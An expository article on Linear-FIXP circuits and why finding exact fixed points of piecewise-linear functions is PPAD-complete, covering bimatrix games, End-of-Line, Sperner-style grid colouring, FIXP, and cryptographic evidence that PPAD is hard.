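# Linear-FIXP circuits and the PPAD-hardness of computing fixed points of piecewise-linear functions

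## What does it mean that finding a fixed point or an equilibrium is PPAD-hard?

A fixed point of a function F is a point x such that F(x) = x. Finding an equilibrium in economics or game theory often means finding a fixed point. Classical theorems guarantee that broad families of functions have fixed points, but they do not give a fast way to compute them.

A Linear-FIXP circuit describes a function from a cube to itself using only maximum, addition, and multiplication by a rational constant. The function is piecewise-linear, meaning that it is continuous and its graph consists of finitely many flat pieces. Finding a fixed point of such a function is still as hard as any problem in the complexity class PPAD. Mehta showed in *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2014) that this is true even for circuits with two inputs. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is exactly as hard.

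### Games and Nash equilibria

In a bimatrix game, the first player chooses one of m actions and the second player chooses one of n. Two m × n matrices, A and B, give the payoffs. If the players choose actions i and j, the first receives Aᵢⱼ and the second receives Bᵢⱼ. Players may also randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities, one for each action, that add up to 1. When the players use mixed strategies x and y, their expected payoffs are xᵀAy and xᵀBy.

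A pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. There is an equivalent condition that is easier to work with. Against y, the first player's action i earns (Ay)ᵢ. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of these numbers, so it reaches the maximum only if all its weight lies on actions that reach the maximum themselves. The pair is therefore an equilibrium exactly when both players put positive probability only on best replies:

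- if xᵢ > 0, then (Ay)ᵢ is the largest entry of Ay;
- if yⱼ > 0, then (xᵀB)ⱼ is the largest entry of xᵀB.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the second player shows heads with probability q, heads earns the first player 2q − 1 on average and tails earns 1 − 2q. In an equilibrium, q cannot be above 1/2, because the first player would then always show heads, and the second player's only best reply would be tails, making q = 0. Similarly, q cannot be below 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the first player, so in the game's only equilibrium both players show heads with probability 1/2.

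The computational difficulty in the best-reply condition lies in finding which actions have positive probability. If these were known, the remaining conditions would be linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming solves quickly, but there are about 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ ways to choose them. In zero-sum games such as matching pennies, where B = −A, linear programming finds an equilibrium without guessing these actions. For general bimatrix games, the classical method is the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964, which works very well in practice but takes exponentially many steps on some games.

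### Brouwer's theorem and Nash's use of it

Every finite game, including every bimatrix game, has at least one equilibrium. John Nash proved this in 1950, and his original proof used Brouwer's fixed point theorem, as Chen, Deng and Teng recount in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). This theorem guarantees that every continuous function from a convex, closed and bounded body (such as a cube or a triangle) to itself has a fixed point. In one dimension, the graph of such a function is a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal.

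Nash's idea was to write down a function on pairs of mixed strategies whose fixed points are the equilibria. For each action i of the first player, let gᵢ be the amount by which that action would beat the player's present payoff, or 0 if it would not:

gᵢ = max(0, (Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy).

The function replaces xᵢ by (xᵢ + gᵢ) / (1 + g₁ + … + gₘ), and does the same for the second player. In matching pennies, suppose both players show heads with certainty. The second player loses 1 but would win 1 by switching to tails, a gain of 2, so the function changes that player's probabilities of heads and tails from (1, 0) to (1/3, 2/3).

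At an equilibrium all the gains are zero, so the function leaves the pair of strategies unchanged. Conversely, suppose the pair is a fixed point. Some action that the first player uses must earn no more than the average, so its gain is zero. If any of the first player's other gains were positive, the denominator would exceed 1 and the probability of this action would shrink. So all the first player's gains are zero. The same argument applies to the second player, so the pair is an equilibrium. Since the function is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it has a fixed point, but the argument doesn't show where that point is.

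### Why NP-hardness is the wrong yardstick

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems with such algorithms. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. To show that a problem is probably intractable, researchers normally show that it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

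Every game has an equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. For this reason, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, whose work led to the hardness results for games, count finding an equilibrium among the rare problems to which NP-hardness cannot apply. Problems that ask for more than any one equilibrium can be NP-hard. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has a second equilibrium.

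Asking for the equilibrium itself is unlikely to get around the obstacle, as Megiddo and Papadimitriou showed in 1991. Suppose there were two fast procedures, one that turned any formula into a game and another that used any equilibrium of that game to determine whether the formula was satisfiable. The game for an unsatisfiable formula would still have an equilibrium. Anyone given that equilibrium could check it and run the second procedure to confirm that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short, checkable proof that it is unsatisfiable, so NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers think is false.

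### End-of-Line and the class PPAD

In a search problem, each input has a set of acceptable solutions, all short and quick to check, and the task is to output any one of them. The problem is total if every input has at least one solution. TFNP is the class of all total search problems.

A polynomial-time reduction from problem Q to problem R consists of two fast procedures. One turns an input of Q into an input of R, and the other turns any solution for that input of R into a solution for the original input of Q. If Q reduces to R, a fast algorithm for R gives a fast algorithm for Q. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it is also in the class.

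Researchers sort total problems by the reason a solution must exist. For PPAD ("polynomial parity argument, directed"), which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the early 1990s, the reason is a fact about directed graphs. If every node has at most one incoming edge and at most one outgoing edge, the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated nodes. Each path has two ends, so if there is one end there must be another.

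End-of-Line turns this fact into a computational problem. The nodes are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The input is a pair of Boolean circuits: S computes a proposed successor for each node and P a proposed predecessor. There is an edge from u to v when the two agree, that is, when S(u) = v and P(v) = u. The all-zero string has a successor and no predecessor, so it is a known end. The task is to find any other end. In the formulation of *Hardness Amplification of Optimization Problems* (2019), a node x is a solution if

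- P(S(x)) ≠ x, so that x has no outgoing edge, or
- S(P(x)) ≠ x and x is not the all-zero string, so that x has no incoming edge and is not the end already known.

With three bits, the circuits might describe the path 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, and following the arrows leads to the solution, 110. With 300 bits, the circuits can still be small, but the path may run through more nodes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Either end of any other path is also a solution, but we don't know where to look for one.

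PPAD is the class of total search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-Line reduces to it.

### The grid colouring problem

A colouring problem connects End-of-Line, which contains no geometry, to Brouwer's theorem, which is about continuous functions. Mehta calls this colouring problem 2D-Brouwer, though "grid colouring problem" is more descriptive.

The grid consists of the points (p₁, p₂) whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. A Boolean circuit with 2n input bits assigns each point one of the colours 0, 1 and 2. The circuit may colour the interior in any way at all, but on the boundary it must obey three rules:

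- points on the bottom edge (p₂ = 0) have colour 2;
- points on the left edge (p₁ = 0), except the bottom corner, have colour 1;
- all other boundary points have colour 0.

The task is to find a trichromatic square, a unit square whose four corners show all three colours.

Colour 2 represents a step up, colour 1 a step to the right, and colour 0 a diagonal step down and to the left. The boundary rules ensure that no step leads out of the grid. The three steps add up to zero, so they can cancel at a trichromatic square, which makes it a discrete analogue of a fixed point.

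Such a square always exists, by a version of Sperner's lemma of 1928. Here is a grid with n = 2. The rules fix the colours of the twelve boundary points, and the colours of the four interior points are arbitrary.

| | p₁ = 0 | p₁ = 1 | p₁ = 2 | p₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p₂ = 3** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **p₂ = 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **p₂ = 1** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **p₂ = 0** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

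We cut each unit square into two triangles along the diagonal from its lower left to its upper right corner, and call a side of a triangle a door if one of its endpoints has colour 1 and the other colour 2. The outer boundary has exactly one door, at the bottom of the left edge, between (0, 0) and (0, 1). We enter through it. The first triangle is coloured 2, 1 and 1, so it has a second door, the diagonal. This leads to a triangle coloured 2, 2 and 1, whose other door leads into the square to the right. There we enter a triangle coloured 2, 1 and 2, whose other door is the top side, between (1, 1) and (2, 1). That door leads up into the central square, to a triangle coloured 1, 2 and 0, which has no second door. The walk therefore ends in the central square, which is trichromatic.

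The walk ends the same way whatever the interior colours are. A triangle with a door has two doors if it lacks colour 0 and one if it shows all three colours, so the walk never has more than one exit. It cannot return to a triangle it has already passed through, because that triangle would need a third door, and it cannot leave the grid, because the only outer door is the one it entered by. The grid is finite, so the walk must stop, and it can stop only in a three-coloured triangle.

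This argument also shows that the grid colouring problem is in PPAD. The triangles are the nodes, and an edge leads through each door in the direction that keeps colour 1 on the left. The next or previous triangle can be found by evaluating the colouring circuit at a few points. The triangle behind the outer door is the known end.

Proving hardness requires the opposite construction, which takes the two circuits of End-of-Line and embeds its paths in a grid. Papadimitriou did this in three dimensions, where paths have room to pass around one another. In the plane they may have to cross. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng solved this problem in 2006 by having the two paths exchange their continuations at a crossing, so that they turn away from each other. This changes which ends belong together but neither creates nor destroys an end. They thereby proved that the two-dimensional problem is also PPAD-complete.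 Mehta's theorem on circuits with two inputs starts from this result.

### What PPAD-hardness does and does not prove

A proof that a problem is PPAD-hard shows that it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding fixed points of Linear-FIXP circuits would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for End-of-Line, the grid colouring problem and everything else in PPAD. That includes finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game, which Chen and colleagues proved PPAD-complete.

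Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists, and P = PPAD remains possible. A fast algorithm for NP problems would also solve every total search problem, including those in PPAD, so a proof that PPAD differs from P would also prove that P differs from NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed P versus NP as unsolved on 28 November 2026. As far as anyone knows, P could differ from NP even if PPAD problems were easy. In this sense, PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.

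PPAD-hardness also concerns the worst case. A PPAD-hard problem may have many easy instances, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually runs fast in practice, which suggests that many games of practical interest are easy.

Some lower bounds hold without any assumption, but only for restricted algorithms. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that an algorithm that can only evaluate a function, with no access to its description, needs exponentially many evaluations to find a discrete fixed point, even in two dimensions. Later work extended the bound to randomized and quantum algorithms. A fast algorithm would therefore have to use the structure of the circuit. It is hard to see how to do this in general, but nobody has proved it impossible.

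### Evidence from cryptography

The most persuasive evidence that PPAD is not in P comes from cryptography. Since 2015, researchers have shown that if certain cryptographic schemes are secure, one can generate instances of End-of-Line that are hard on average, not just in the worst case.

A common way to do this starts from a long computation with no known shortcut. Each node on the line holds an intermediate state of the computation and a short proof that the state is correct. The successor circuit performs the next step and updates the proof, and extra bookkeeping makes it possible to go backwards. The line runs from the start of the computation to its result. Anyone who finds an end has either obtained the result, which should take too long, or forged a second valid proof, which the cryptographic assumption makes infeasible.

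The first results of this kind relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very powerful way of scrambling programs. Later results use more ordinary assumptions. Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *SNARGs and PPAD Hardness from the Decisional Diffie-Hellman Assumption*, assumed that a problem about powers in a finite group can't be solved even in moderately exponential time. Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025), in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, used learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. They assumed only that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, plus one further assumption that they call widely believed.

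Evidence of this sort is only as good as its assumptions. In November 2026 Anthropic circulated a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of LWE. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that practical schemes add for efficiency. Anthropic reported no better attack on plain LWE, which lacks this structure, and some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind plain LWE. The PPAD result uses plain LWE, so it stands. Even a quantum attack on plain LWE would not put PPAD in P, since P concerns ordinary computers.

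The Diffie–Hellman evidence is harder to judge. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They did not name the schemes, and said only that the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. Diffie–Hellman problems underlie much of the older cryptography. Until the details are public, it seems wise to rely on LWE instead.

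A result from November 2026 avoids such assumptions by working in the random oracle model, an idealised setting where everyone, including the person trying to solve the problem, can look up values of one shared random function. Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026), in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, proved that PPAD is hard on average in this model, meaning that one can efficiently generate instances that any solver making polynomially many look-ups has only a negligible chance of solving. The question had long been open, and they credit ChatGPT 6 with the original proof, which they then simplified.

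The new proof is independent of the earlier evidence. As far as Fleming and colleagues know, all previous average-case hardness results for PPAD established the hardness of UEoPL, a smaller class inside PPAD whose problems have more structure. If UEoPL turned out to be easy, those results would all fail, but the new one would still hold because it does not rely on UEoPL. However, the new proof uses a random oracle, which real programs don't have, and hardness in that model does not automatically carry over to ordinary circuits.

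As of 2026, it is also unknown whether the existence of one-way functions alone implies even worst-case hardness for PPAD. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert, and almost all of cryptography needs one. Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), include a proof that if NP contains problems that are hard on average, then so does the class of total search problems, at least when that class allows a little extra advice for each input length. Roughgarden listed the corresponding statement for PPAD as an open problem.

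## How does a circuit of max, addition and scaling gates define a fixed-point problem?

A fast algorithm for finding fixed points has to work from a description of the function. In Linear-FIXP, this description is a circuit, which is a list of simple arithmetic steps.

### The circuit

A circuit with d inputs is a list of gates g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on. Each gate produces one number, in one of five ways:

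- the first d gates are the inputs x₁, …, x_d;
- a constant gate produces a fixed rational number;
- a max gate produces max(gⱼ, gₖ);
- an addition gate produces gⱼ + gₖ;
- a scaling gate produces ζ·gⱼ, where ζ is a fixed rational number.

Each gate takes its inputs only from gates earlier in the list, so the wiring has no loops and a single pass through the list computes every value. The last d gates are the outputs. The circuit computes a function F that must map the cube [0, 1]ᵈ to itself, and the problem is to find a point x in the cube with F(x) = x.

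The size of a circuit is the number of inputs and gates plus the number of bits needed to write all its constants, with numerators and denominators in binary. Scaling by 2¹⁰⁰ adds only about a hundred to the size. A polynomial-time algorithm must finish in time polynomial in this size. The circuit's inputs can be any real numbers, but the algorithm reads only the circuit's description and computes with fractions.

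Such a circuit always computes a piecewise-linear function. Adding or scaling linear expressions, with constant terms allowed, gives another linear expression, and a max gate selects the larger of two expressions. For a given input to the circuit, we can record which expression each max gate selects. The inputs with the same record form a region bounded by flat faces, and on that region each output of the circuit is a single linear expression. A circuit with r max gates has at most 2ʳ records, so its function has at most 2ʳ pieces. The pieces agree where they meet because every gate is continuous.

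### Building other operations

A few gates are enough to build several other useful operations:

- subtraction: a − b = a + (−1)·b
- minimum: min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b)
- absolute value: |a| = max(a, −a)
- clipping to [0, 1]: clip(a) = max(0, min(1, a))

Clipping leaves a number between 0 and 1 unchanged, and replaces smaller numbers with 0 and larger ones with 1. The basic gates can clip a number a by computing max(0, −max(−1, −a)).

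A circuit of these gates cannot round a number down to an integer or output 1 when x ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise, because those functions jump and the gates compute only continuous functions. It also cannot multiply two inputs together, because the graph of x·x is curved and these gates produce only flat pieces.

### Keeping the outputs inside the cube

Checking whether a circuit maps the cube to itself is NP-hard. We can turn any logical formula into a circuit by replacing "and" with min, "or" with max and "not a" with 1 − a. If the formula is satisfiable, the circuit outputs 1 at a satisfying assignment. Conversely, if the output exceeds 1/2 at some point of the cube, rounding each coordinate of that point to 0 or 1 gives a satisfying assignment. If we double the output, it therefore exceeds 1, and so leaves the cube, at some point exactly when the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard to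 decide.

If we clip every output to the cube's range, the circuit maps the cube to itself whatever the other gates do, so we don't need to test whether it does. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point. If the original circuit already mapped the cube to itself, clipping doesn't change its outputs on the cube.

If the original function does not map the cube into itself, clipping can create new fixed points, but only on the boundary of the cube. For example, the function x + 1/4 has no fixed point, but its clipped version has one at x = 1. At a fixed point in the interior of the cube, every clipped output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so clipping changed none of them and the point is also a fixed point of the original function.

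Clipping also removes fixed points outside the cube, which is why Mehta uses it before turning a circuit into a game. For example, the function max(1/2, 2x − 3) maps [0, 1] to itself and has fixed points at 1/2 and 3, and clipping removes the one at 3.

The unit cube is only a convention. If F maps the larger cube [0, N]ᵈ to itself, then F(Nx)/N maps the unit cube to itself, and its fixed points are the fixed points of F, each divided by N. The rescaling takes one extra scaling gate for each input and each output.

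### A short circuit with exponentially many pieces

The tent map is the function T(x) = min(2x, 2 − 2x) on [0, 1]. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0. Here is a circuit for it, with its values at two inputs.

| Gate | Expression | At x = 1/4 | At x = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ (input) | x | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| g₂ (constant) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| g₃ = −1·g₁ | −x | −1/4 | −2/3 |
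| g₄ = g₁ + g₂ | x − 1 | −3/4 | −1/3 |
| g₅ = max(g₃, g₄) | max(−x, x − 1) | −1/4 | −1/3 |
| g₆ = −2·g₅ | min(2x, 2 − 2x) | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The last column shows that 2/3 is a fixed point. The only other one is 0, since 2x = x gives x = 0 on the left piece and 2 − 2x = x gives x = 2/3 on the right piece.

To compute T(T(x)), we add another copy of the last four gates that takes g₆ as input instead of g₁. Applying T n times takes 4n + 2 gates, but the number of pieces grows much faster. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) goes from 0 to 1, and as x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) goes back to 0. Applying T once more therefore squeezes the old graph into the left half of the interval and puts its mirror image in the right half, which doubles the number of pieces and their steepness.

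After n applications there are 2ⁿ pieces, whose slopes alternate between 2ⁿ and −2ⁿ. Each piece runs from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so it crosses the diagonal exactly once. If we number the pieces from the left, starting with k = 0, the crossing is at k/(2ⁿ − 1) when k is even and at (k + 1)/(2ⁿ + 1) when k is odd. These points are all different, so there are exactly 2ⁿ fixed points. For n = 2 they are 0, 2/5, 2/3 and 4/5.

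With n = 100, the circuit has 402 gates and the function has about 10³⁰ pieces. Given a list of the pieces, we could easily find a fixed point by solving the linear equations F(x) = x on each piece and checking whether the solution lies there. But the list is so much longer than the circuit that this method takes time exponential in the size of the circuit.

A function with many linear pieces can still have a fixed point that is easy to find. The tent map has an obvious one at 0, and binary search quickly finds a fixed point for any circuit with a single input.

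### The class Linear-FIXP

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, defined Linear-FIXP as the class of search problems that reduce in polynomial time to finding an exact fixed point of such a circuit, and proved that it equals PPAD. The name is slightly misleading because "linear" here means piecewise-linear, as Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2024) point out in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*. Finding a fixed point of a truly linear function would only require solving a system of linear equations.

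In Linear-FIXP, the number of inputs may grow with the problem. In Mehta's class kD-Linear-FIXP, the circuit has k inputs and k outputs for a constant k, but it can still have any number of gates. A 2D-Linear-FIXP circuit therefore maps a square to itself, possibly with an enormous number of linear pieces.

### A two-player game as a circuit

Nash's function, whose fixed points are the equilibria of a game, is not piecewise-linear even for two players, because it multiplies and divides probabilities. Etessami and Yannakakis use another function with the same fixed points. It adds each action's payoff against the other players' current strategies to that action's probability. It then subtracts a number t from all of a player's totals and replaces negative results with 0, where t is set so that the results add up to 1.

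If this leaves the strategies unchanged, then every action with positive probability earns exactly t, and every other action earns at most t. This is the best-reply condition, so the strategies form an equilibrium. Conversely, at an equilibrium, t is the player's payoff and the strategies stay unchanged.

A circuit can find t by sorting the player's totals, which takes only max and min gates. For each number l, it adds up the l largest totals, subtracts 1 and divides by l. The largest of these results is t. In a two-player game the payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so Linear-FIXP gates can do the whole computation.

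In matching pennies we can describe the strategies by p and q, the probabilities with which the first and second players show heads. The function then simplifies to

F(p, q) = (clip(p + 2q − 1), clip(q + 1 − 2p)).

Each player moves towards the better reply. For example, if the second player usually shows heads, 2q − 1 is positive and the first player shows heads more often. The only fixed point is (1/2, 1/2), the equilibrium of the game.

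Repeatedly feeding the output back in as the next input can fail to find a fixed point, even in this example. Starting at (1, 1), the function moves to (1, 0), then (0, 0), then (0, 1), then back to (1, 1). Starting near the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2) doesn't help, because each step multiplies the distance from it by √5 until the clipping takes effect.

### Gates that truncate their values

Some reductions must represent each gate's value by something with a limited range, such as the position of a cut in an interval. For this purpose, *Consensus-Halving* (Filos-Ratsikas, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant in which every value lies between −1 and 1. It has only addition and scaling gates, and results above 1 become 1 and those below −1 become −1. The constants must also lie in this range, and the function maps [−1, 1]² to itself.

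Ordinary gates can simulate these truncated gates, because truncation is a maximum and a minimum. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove the converse in three steps.

1. They clip the outputs of the original circuit to [0, 1]. The circuit then also accepts inputs from [−1, 1], but all its fixed points still lie in the original square.
2. They shrink all the values so that truncation never takes effect. If no constant is larger than c in absolute value, with c ≥ 2, each new gate can increase the largest value by at most a factor of c. After n gates no value exceeds M = cⁿ⁺¹. They divide the inputs and constants by M, so that every gate produces 1/M times its old value, and multiply the outputs by M at the end. The number M may be huge, but it takes only polynomially many bits to write.
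3. They replace the max gates, using truncation to do the work. To compute max(x, 0), they add −1 to x and then add 1. If x is negative, the first addition truncates to −1 and the second gives 0. If x is not negative, nothing is truncated and the result is x. The maximum of x and y then follows from max(x, y) = 2·(x/2 + max(y/2 − x/2, 0)), where the halving keeps the difference in range.

The new circuit computes the same function on the square, so it has the same fixed points. The argument requires exact arithmetic, because multiplying by M at the end could greatly amplify small errors in the gates.

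### FIXP, where the circuit may multiply

In a three-player game, the payoff from an action depends on the probability that the second player chooses j and the third chooses k. A Linear-FIXP circuit cannot compute this probability because it is the product of two others. FIXP is the larger class in which gates may also multiply two computed values. Etessami and Yannakakis originally allowed division and roots too, but showed that addition, multiplication, max and rational constants give the same class.

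Multiplication makes the numbers grow much faster. Starting from 2, squaring n times gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has exponentially many bits. More importantly, a function that uses multiplication may have only irrational fixed points. The function 1 − x·x maps [0, 1] to itself, and its only fixed point there is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. A Linear-FIXP circuit, by contrast, always has a rational fixed point that is short enough to write down.

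Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an equilibrium of a game with three or more players is FIXP-complete. One direction is straightforward, since a FIXP circuit can compute Nash's function. For the other, they turn a circuit into a game:

1. They rewrite the circuit so that every value lies between 0 and 1.
2. They represent each gate by a pair of actions. If the gate's value is v, the two probabilities must be in the ratio v to 1 − v.
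3. They choose payoffs that enforce the arithmetic. For a multiplication gate, for example, the players can be in equilibrium only if v is the product of the two values that the gate reads. Additional players, playing a version of matching pennies, make sure that every gate receives the same total probability.
4. They use the circuit's outputs as its inputs, so that any equilibrium gives a fixed point.

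The resulting game has ten players, and a further construction reduces it to three. Each coordinate of the fixed point is a known multiple of one probability in the equilibrium, so a good approximation to the equilibrium gives a good approximation to the fixed point.

### Equilibria and sums of square roots

An irrational equilibrium cannot be written out exactly, so the natural task is to find strategies close to one. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that for three players, finding such strategies is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which is to decide, given positive integers d₁, …, dₙ and k, whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ ≤ k. This problem arises, for example, when checking whether a route through points with whole-number coordinates is no longer than a given length.

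The comparison is difficult because the two sides can be very close. For instance, √6 + √57 is about 9.9993, so rounding to two decimal places would not show whether it is less than 10. Equality can be tested quickly, and if the sides differ, enough digits will show which is larger, but the number of digits needed might be exponential. When Etessami and Yannakakis wrote in 2010, researchers had been trying since the 1970s to determine whether the problem is even in NP.

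The reduction builds a game with a single equilibrium, in which two of the first player's probabilities are proportional to the sum of square roots and to k. In the four-player version, the fourth player has two actions, whose expected payoffs are those two probabilities. The fourth player therefore chooses the first action with probability 1 if the sum is larger than k and with probability 0 if it is smaller. An estimate of this probability with an error below 1/2 is enough to tell whether the sum is larger or smaller than k. The three-player construction is slightly different, and the corresponding probability is either 0 or as close to 1 as desired.

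This hardness applies to finding strategies near a true equilibrium. Finding strategies from which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching is easier, and is in PPAD for any number of players. In games with three or more players, such strategies can be very far from every equilibrium.

Knowing which actions have positive probability in an equilibrium makes a bimatrix game easy to solve. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that with three players, approximating the equilibrium is still at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, even when the equilibrium is known to be unique and to use every action.

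## Why does finding an exact fixed point of such a circuit belong to PPAD?

A problem belongs to PPAD if we can solve it by following a path through a finite directed graph. A circuit's inputs vary continuously, so they don't provide separate nodes for such a path. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore follow a path on a very fine grid to a point that the function barely moves, then use linear programming to turn that point into an exact fixed point.

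### Almost fixed versus near a fixed point

A weak ε-fixed point is a point that F moves by at most ε in every coordinate. A strong ε-fixed point is within ε of a true fixed point in every coordinate. Evaluating F once is enough to check the weak property, but the strong property is harder to check because it depends on where the true fixed points are.

A strong approximation is also a weak one if F does not stretch distances too much. Suppose F never increases a distance by more than a factor of L, and x is within ε of a fixed point x*. Then F(x) is within Lε of F(x*) = x*, so F moves x by at most (L + 1)ε. For a Linear-FIXP circuit, L can be exponentially large, but it has only polynomially many digits, so polynomially many extra digits of precision are enough to keep this bound small.

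The converse can fail badly. The function F(x) = max(0, x − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) on [0, 1] moves no point by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so every point is a weak 2⁻¹⁰⁰-fixed point. But the only true fixed point is 0, and the point 1 is as far from it as possible. If ε < 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however, every weak ε-fixed point lies within ε of 0, and such an ε can be written in about a hundred bits.

For two-player games, Etessami and Yannakakis show that an ε with polynomially many bits is enough for any distance δ. If neither player can gain more than ε by switching, the strategies are within δ of an equilibrium. With three players, even an ε that takes exponentially many bits to write down may not be small enough. In some games, no player can gain more than ε by switching, yet the strategies are at distance almost 1 from the only equilibrium.

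### Following a path to a weak fixed point

The first stage extends the walk through coloured triangles to any number of dimensions. For a function with d inputs, Etessami and Yannakakis first move the problem from the cube to a simplex, the set of points with d + 1 nonnegative coordinates that add up to 1. This is a triangle when d = 2 and a tetrahedron when d = 3. They then proceed as follows:

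1. Divide the simplex into tiny cells. Each cell is itself a small simplex with d + 1 corners, all on a regular grid.
2. Colour each grid point with the number of a coordinate that the function decreases. There is always one unless the point is fixed, because the coordinates add up to 1 both before and after. A fixed point takes the number of its largest coordinate.
3. Walk from cell to cell through faces that show the first d colours, until reaching a cell that shows all d + 1.

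In the final cell, each coordinate has a corner where it does not increase. The corners are so close together that no coordinate rises by more than a tiny amount anywhere in the cell. The changes add up to zero, so no coordinate falls by more than d times this amount. Every point of the cell is therefore a weak fixed point, although the cell may contain no true fixed point.

There may be exponentially many cells, but each has a short name, and evaluating the circuit at a cell's corners shows which neighbours the path connects it to. The circuit never multiplies two computed values, so the numbers stay short and each evaluation is fast.

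PPAD also requires the edges to have directions, and the cell alone must determine them. Scarf's algorithm, the classical method for approximating fixed points, doesn't meet this requirement because it records which face it entered a cell through and leaves by the other. Including the entrance in the cell's name would create two copies of every cell. One copy of the starting cell would then be the end of a reversed path, which is a useless solution because it is known in advance. Etessami and Yannakakis instead compute the direction from the order of the colours around the cell and the order in which the coordinates change from corner to corner. This extends the two-dimensional rule of keeping one colour on the left.

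### From a weak fixed point to an exact one

The second stage uses the circuit's linear pieces. For a circuit with d inputs, the whole procedure is:

1. Choose a sufficiently small ε and find a weak ε-fixed point y.
2. Evaluate the circuit at y and record which input each max gate selects. On the piece where these selections are correct, F(x) = Cx + c for some matrix C and vector c. Linear inequalities Ax ≤ b describe this piece, including its boundary.
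3. Solve a linear program with the unknowns x and z: minimize z subject to Ax ≤ b and −z ≤ (Cx + c − x)ᵢ ≤ z for every coordinate i.
4. Output x.

The number z is an upper bound on how far F moves x in any coordinate, so the linear program finds, among the points on the piece, one that F moves least. The point y, with z = ε, satisfies all the constraints, so the minimum is between 0 and ε. We still have to show that it is exactly 0.

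A linear program of this kind reaches its minimum at a vertex, where d + 1 of the constraints hold with equality and determine x and z. We can clear the denominators so that all coefficients are integers with at most p bits. By Cramer's rule, z is then a fraction whose denominator is the determinant of a (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix of these integers. The determinant is a sum of (d + 1)! products, so its absolute value is at most

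D = (d + 1)! · 2ᵖ⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾.

The numerator is an integer, so z is either 0 or at least 1/D. If we chose ε < 1/D, the minimum is less than 1/D, so it must be 0, which means that F(x) = x.

D is enormous, but it has only polynomially many bits, and so does a suitable ε. Such an ε is small enough to guarantee an exact solution and has few enough bits for the path-following stage, so the exact problem is in PPAD.

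The tent map T(x) = min(2x, 2 − 2x) illustrates this. Since T(0.66) = 0.68, the point 0.66 is a weak 0.02-fixed point. It lies on the piece x ≥ 1/2, where T(x) = 2 − 2x, so the linear program minimizes z subject to 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 and −z ≤ 2 − 3x ≤ z. The minimum is z = 0, at the exact fixed point x = 2/3.

On the right piece, the vertices (x, z) are (2/3, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1). On the left piece, they are (0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). Since z is never strictly between 0 and 1/2 at a vertex, any ε below 1/2 is small enough for the tent map. The result may not be the nearest fixed point. Starting from 0.4, which the map sends to 0.8, the program stays on the left piece and finds 0, although 2/3 is closer.

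The function F(x) = max(0, x − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) shows what happens when ε is too large. If we start from y = 1, every point on the piece containing y moves by exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the program's minimum is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If ε is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, y must lie on the other piece, where the program finds the fixed point 0.

The linear program uses the circuit's gates, and no method that only evaluates the function could replace it. Etessami and Yannakakis note that if an algorithm can only evaluate a function and knows a bound on how much the function stretches distances, no finite number of evaluations is enough for a strong approximation, although exponentially many are enough for a weak one.

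### Why there is always a rational fixed point

The same linear program shows that every Linear-FIXP circuit has a rational fixed point with polynomially many bits. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point y, which may be irrational. On the piece containing y, the program's minimum is 0, and a vertex with rational coordinates of polynomially many bits attains this minimum.

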